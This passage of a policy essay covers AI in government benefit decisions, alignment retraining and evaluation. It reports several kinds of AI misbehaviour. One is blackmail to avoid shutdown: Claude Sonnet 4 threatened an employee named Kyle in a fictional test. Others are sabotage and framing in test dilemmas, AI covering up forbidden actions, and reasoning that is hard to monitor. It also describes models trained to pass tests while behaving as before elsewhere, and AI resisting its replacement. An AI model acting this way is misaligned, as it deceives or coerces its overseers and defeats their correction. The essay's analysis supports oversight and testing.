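Testing also becomes easier. DEWR could run its past cancellations through both versions overnight and list every case whose result changed. It could then ask experienced officials to decide a sample by hand and compare their decisions with the new results. DEWR's later review suggests that about two thirds of these people would have kept their payments if the discretion had been used properly. If the model still cancelled nine payments in ten under the new instruction, staff would have good reason to stop it.

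Most of the decision now depends on the word "appropriate", and nobody can read how the model applies it. An auditor can find the line of ordinary code that cancels a payment, but an agency using a model has to infer the rule from the model's decisions, for example by changing one fact in a case at a time. If the model keeps the payment of someone who attended two hours late and cancels that of someone who attended the next morning, the threshold lies between the two. The threshold may be different for a parent or for someone who has just left hospital.

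Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal how it reached a decision. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A letter to a job seeker could therefore give sensible reasons that had little to do with the result.

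The threshold can also move even if nobody at the agency changes anything. Suppose the supplier trains a new version to be more suspicious of forged documents because other customers asked for it. The new version may also give less weight to an illness without a medical certificate. An agency that keeps its test cases can detect this by rerunning them. Ho and colleagues point out that the White House's purchasing memorandum encourages agencies to make suppliers go back to the previous version if a new one fails to meet performance standards. This is possible only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

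Automation also raises a legal problem, because parliament gave the discretion to officials. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) notes that automating a discretionary decision may leave nobody lawfully exercising the discretion. The model could instead make a recommendation and leave the decision to an official, as in Nevada. Officials there say people review every decision, but a former deputy director at the US Labor Department worried about staff who only "have to check a box" while under pressure to clear a backlog.

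The model could instead list the circumstances that matter and the facts missing from the notes, and the official would have to decide without a recommendation. This would save less time, and it would depend on someone asking the job seeker for the missing facts.

### How far retraining changes a model

If the fault lies in the training, the agency needs the developer to correct it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of how a developer does this. It comes from Anthropic, whose written constitution describes how its Claude models should act. Anthropic has Claude generate documents, stories and conversations that reflect the constitution, then trains the model on them, because rewriting the constitution does not in itself change a model.

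The researchers measured the effect with three fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works for an organisation and learns from emails that an employee named Kyle is about to erase the model and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the harmful option after different kinds of extra training, averaged across the three dilemmas. A token is a word or part of a word.

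| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

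Correct examples had little effect without the reasons behind them. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet they worked as well as a set of examples 28 times as large. The quality of the conversations also mattered a great deal. Claude wrote a first answer to each question, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 percent.

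They also ran a broader set of automated audits that did not resemble any of the training. Training on examples close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had trained an earlier public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successors. A government supplier could make the same mistake by training a model on the agency's own test cases. The model would then pass the tests but might treat other claimants as it did before.

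In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement from such documents also lasted through later training in which the model learns by trial and reward.

Two of the findings concern choices that agencies don't think of as choices about values. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Government chatbots often have their own names, so it would be worth running the tests under the name the public will see. The researchers also blamed much of the original problem on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. A model that behaves well when it answers questions may need separate testing before an agency lets it change payment records.

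Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they experimented mainly on older and smaller models and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Their dilemmas also involve conduct that almost everyone condemns. They did not try to change how strictly a model judges a late form, a matter on which reasonable people disagree and the developer may have no view.

Seven months later, Lindsey, who works on a different team at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging summary of the company's experience, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the first describes the best of many attempts and also reports several that hardly worked. An agency is safer assuming that a correction covers only the situations in which someone has tested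 it.

Time is less of an obstacle than it was with old software. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in a model, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and retrained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, then tried to improve the result. The best methods reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the model's other abilities. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did not do as well.

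Anthropic adds that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. This matters to an agency that uses a commercial model, because the supplier will keep training new versions. All ten faults also had public tests that showed whether a correction had worked, so there was an agreed right answer, as there was with DEWR's quick fixes. There is no public test for whether four weeks without income is an appropriate response to a missed appointment, so an agency would have to write one before it could ask anyone to retrain the model.

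### Letting AI rewrite the old code

Agencies also use AI to replace old software with newer ordinary software. Because the new program still has readable rules, this raises different problems from letting a model decide. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's tests on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that many government systems still use. He says the harder part is preserving the program's business logic, arithmetic precision and behavior in daily operation.

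The usual check runs the same cases through the old and new programs and compares the results to the cent. If a formula produces a weekly benefit of $233.336, COBOL normally cuts off the extra digit and pays $233.33, while a new program might round up and pay $233.34. The comparison flags the difference as a fault. But if the law requires rounding to the nearest cent, the old program was wrong, and a new program that matches it will keep underpaying. If a million people each lose a cent a week, the underpayment totals $520,000 a year. The parallel run of Australia's new calculation engine had the same weakness, but AI makes it more tempting to rely on such a test, because thousands of matching results can look like proof that the program is right.

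One documented public project of this kind is in Croatia, where APIS IT, a public company that runs government digital services, had programs from the early 1990s with little or no documentation and depended on staff who remembered how they worked. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that APIS IT used IBM's AI tool to describe these programs in Croatian and modernise them faster. Documenting the programs went ten times faster, and operators confirmed that the documentation was 100 percent accurate.

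IBM sells the tool, so the figures come from an interested party. The 100 percent figure applies to the descriptions, not the converted programs. An operator can confirm that a description matches what the program does, but this does not show whether the program follows Croatian law.

The descriptions may still be the most valuable part of such a project, because lawyers cannot object to a rule that nobody has written down. With a readable list, they could review the rules before the conversion and mark the ones they think are wrong. The programmers would first reproduce the old results, then correct the marked rules one by one and expect the results to differ at those points. AI has made reading the code cheap enough for a government to do it routinely. *What Alberta found when it pointed 50 agents at its own code* (Friesen, 2026) describes the Canadian province's deputy technology minister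 sitting on stage in Edmonton while his laptop ran one of these agents.

A stricter method is to test the program directly against the law with a machine-checked proof. It takes three steps:

1. Lawyers and programmers write the legal rule as a precise statement, such as "the payment is the entitlement rounded to the nearest cent".
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof that the program meets this statement for every possible input.
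3. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

Nobody could complete the second step for the COBOL program above, and trying to would reveal that the program breaks the rule at $233.336. Comparing it with the old system would never reveal this. The method could also have caught the Australian fault. A formal statement can require that the software never cancel a benefit unless an official has recorded a separate decision to cancel it, even though no formula can determine when a penalty is appropriate. DEWR's program would have failed this requirement because it had no place to record such a decision.

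The value judgement is then made in the first step. For Anna's rent allowance, the statement would have to specify either a calendar month or a yearly average, and a proof can succeed for either. Lawyers would need to check the statement carefully, and the trial of the legal programming language Catala showed how easily they can miss a mistake. A proof also cannot show that a date in the records is right, which was Denmark's main problem, or that a language model has judged someone fairly. It can cover the software around the model, for example by guaranteeing that the model's answer alone never stops a payment.

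### Evaluation as due process

Proofs work for rules that someone can state exactly. For everything else an agency has to measure how often the system goes wrong, and Ho and colleagues argue that the American constitution already requires this. Their argument starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. Courts weigh three things:

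- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguards

Courts deciding due process claims weigh the risk of a wrong decision, and an agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say anything useful about that risk. Ho and colleagues conclude that putting an untested AI system in charge of benefits probably violates due process. They add that it probably also violates purchasing rules that call for testing, and is probably "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which American courts strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions. They admit that none of these laws explicitly requires an evaluation, and suggest that courts, regulators, legislators or purchasing officials could make the duty explicit.

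Testing should be more thorough where more is at stake. Software that digitises documents may need only spot checks, while a system that decides claims on its own needs bias tests, field trials and continuous monitoring. The agency should first measure how well its staff do the same work, then try the system on a small group and compare the results. It should also measure whether people get timely decisions and understand their rights, because a correct answer is of little use to people who cannot understand it.

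The agency needs more than one overall error figure. In an invented example, staff wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 eligible claims and a model wrongly refuses 500. Among the 1,000 claimants with irregular wages, whose claims are hardest to assess, staff wrongly refuse 100 and the model 300. Switching to the model would reduce wrongful refusals overall but triple them for this group.

The article's best evidence that agencies can do this is the telephone line for tax questions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, introduced in 1974. In 1978 a congressional committee asked GAO, the federal audit office, to test the line, and GAO found that about 87 percent of the answers were correct. The IRS objected to the methods GAO used in later audits and in 1988 built its own system of test calls, which GAO found reliable in 1989. In 2023 the IRS reported that about 90 percent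 of its answers on tax law were correct.

In 1989 the IRS also tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. GAO then pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had tested it more. Any agency that gives officials AI recommendations also needs to check whether and how they use them, since good results may come from staff who ignore the recommendations.

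State unemployment offices have no comparable system. When researchers called government offices 2,000 times in 2021, fewer than 40 percent of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person. For about six months during the pandemic, Wisconsin used a tool to clear claims that its system had put on hold. The state estimated error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 percent by comparing the tool's predictions with past staff decisions, and rejected a recommendation to keep testing the tool while it was in use.

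One objection is that a duty to evaluate only AI would favour bad manual systems. Missouri's food stamp agency was so short of staff that people could not get the required interview, and it then refused them for not having had one. No AI was involved. A federal judge found fault with the agency and ordered it to report its waiting times and how many people it refused for this reason. In response to the objection, Ho and colleagues would exempt small trials that have safeguards, let agencies measure staff performance while they introduce the AI, and put more weight on monitoring than on lengthy tests beforehand. Regularly evaluating manual systems as well would be fairer still, but they acknowledge that it would cost more.

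An evaluation can miss errors if it takes its correct answers from the agency's own staff. Michigan's investigators were wrong so often that matching them would have been a very low standard, and Centrelink's checkers had no reason to question the spreading of wages if they followed the agency's guidance. To find such errors, someone outside the normal process, such as a tribunal judge or a claimants' lawyer, must work out the correct results for a sample of cases from the law itself.

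### Whether a value could become permanent

Some people fear that AI will fix values in place for good. They argue that software can run indefinitely and its owner can copy it exactly. If governments rely on AI for most decisions, officials gradually lose the skills and records they would need to decide differently. Each new model learns partly from the output of the last, so it picks up the old values. In the most extreme version of the argument, an AI system also acts to prevent people from replacing it.

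The government record supports the earlier parts of this argument. The closest precedent is a statistical model that Australia uses to predict who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe how its score helped determine what support people received and how much the government paid the companies that provided it. Caseworkers had little room to override the score. The payments encouraged companies to neglect people with complicated problems and concentrate on those who needed little help. The system continued with few fundamental changes for nearly two decades after critics first raised the risks. It may have lasted because it was cheap and everything else had adapted to it, or because the government had little appetite for redesigning it with job seekers.

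Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but leave the final decision to caseworkers. The rigidity therefore came more from how Australia used the model than from the statistics.

Dependence can also grow quickly. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce the previous year and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 new hires. Its leadership wants AI to help the remaining staff do more. When Denmark shut down its debt collection system, officials could go back to collecting by hand, although slowly. An agency without enough trained people cannot go back to manual work, and it also loses the human results it could compare with its AI's.

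There is a small example of values passing from one model to another. When Kutasov and colleagues used an existing model to score and select training examples, the result was worse than when they only removed the examples of bad behaviour. They think the scoring model was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. This resembles a replacement project that uses the old system's output as its standard. The researchers noticed the problem because they had a separate test.

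The record gives much less support for the claim that values could become *permanent*. Even Australia, which spread wages for decades, stopped doing so for new payments, and Denmark and Michigan both replaced their systems. In all seven cases, courts, auditors, journalists or legislators could still object, and no software could stop them. These cases include only the faults that somebody noticed.

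For now, the values in commercial AI may also be too easy to change. A supplier can alter a model for every customer at once, and a new government can rewrite the purchasing rules within months. A claimant could get three different answers in three years with no change in the law, which would have been unlikely with an old mainframe.

The comparison with older systems is limited because Michigan's software never tried to protect itself. The obstacles to changing it were money, lost records and officials who saw no problem. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down, though only in a fictional test. Kutasov and colleagues report that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, never did so in their tests. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Seven cases of passive software cannot show how likely such behaviour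 is to defeat a correction.

The other difference is that the old systems were separate. Denmark's faulty dates affected only Denmark, and the judge who threw out Robert Kester's fraud finding in Michigan did not use the software that had produced it. A few companies now supply models to agencies in many countries. The officials who decide a claim, the referees who hear the appeal and the lawyers who advise the claimant could all rely on the same model. Nevada already uses generative AI to recommend decisions on unemployment claims and planned to use it for appeals too. If both tools miss the same kind of mistake, an appeal may confirm it. A value could then last much longer than in any of the seven systems, even without any AI resisting correction, because the people who should notice the error would be getting the same advice.

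Agencies can reduce this risk fairly cheaply. An appeals body could use a different supplier's model or have referees write down their own view before they see a recommendation. A different model may still share some faults with the first if the two were trained on similar text. An agency that handles 5,000 claims a month could also give a random 2 percent, or 100 claims, to staff who decide them without any AI. If staff and model disagreed on about 10 percent of the 1,200 claims sampled in a year, the agency would know the true rate to within about two percentage points. The sampling would also ensure that some staff still knew how to decide a claim.
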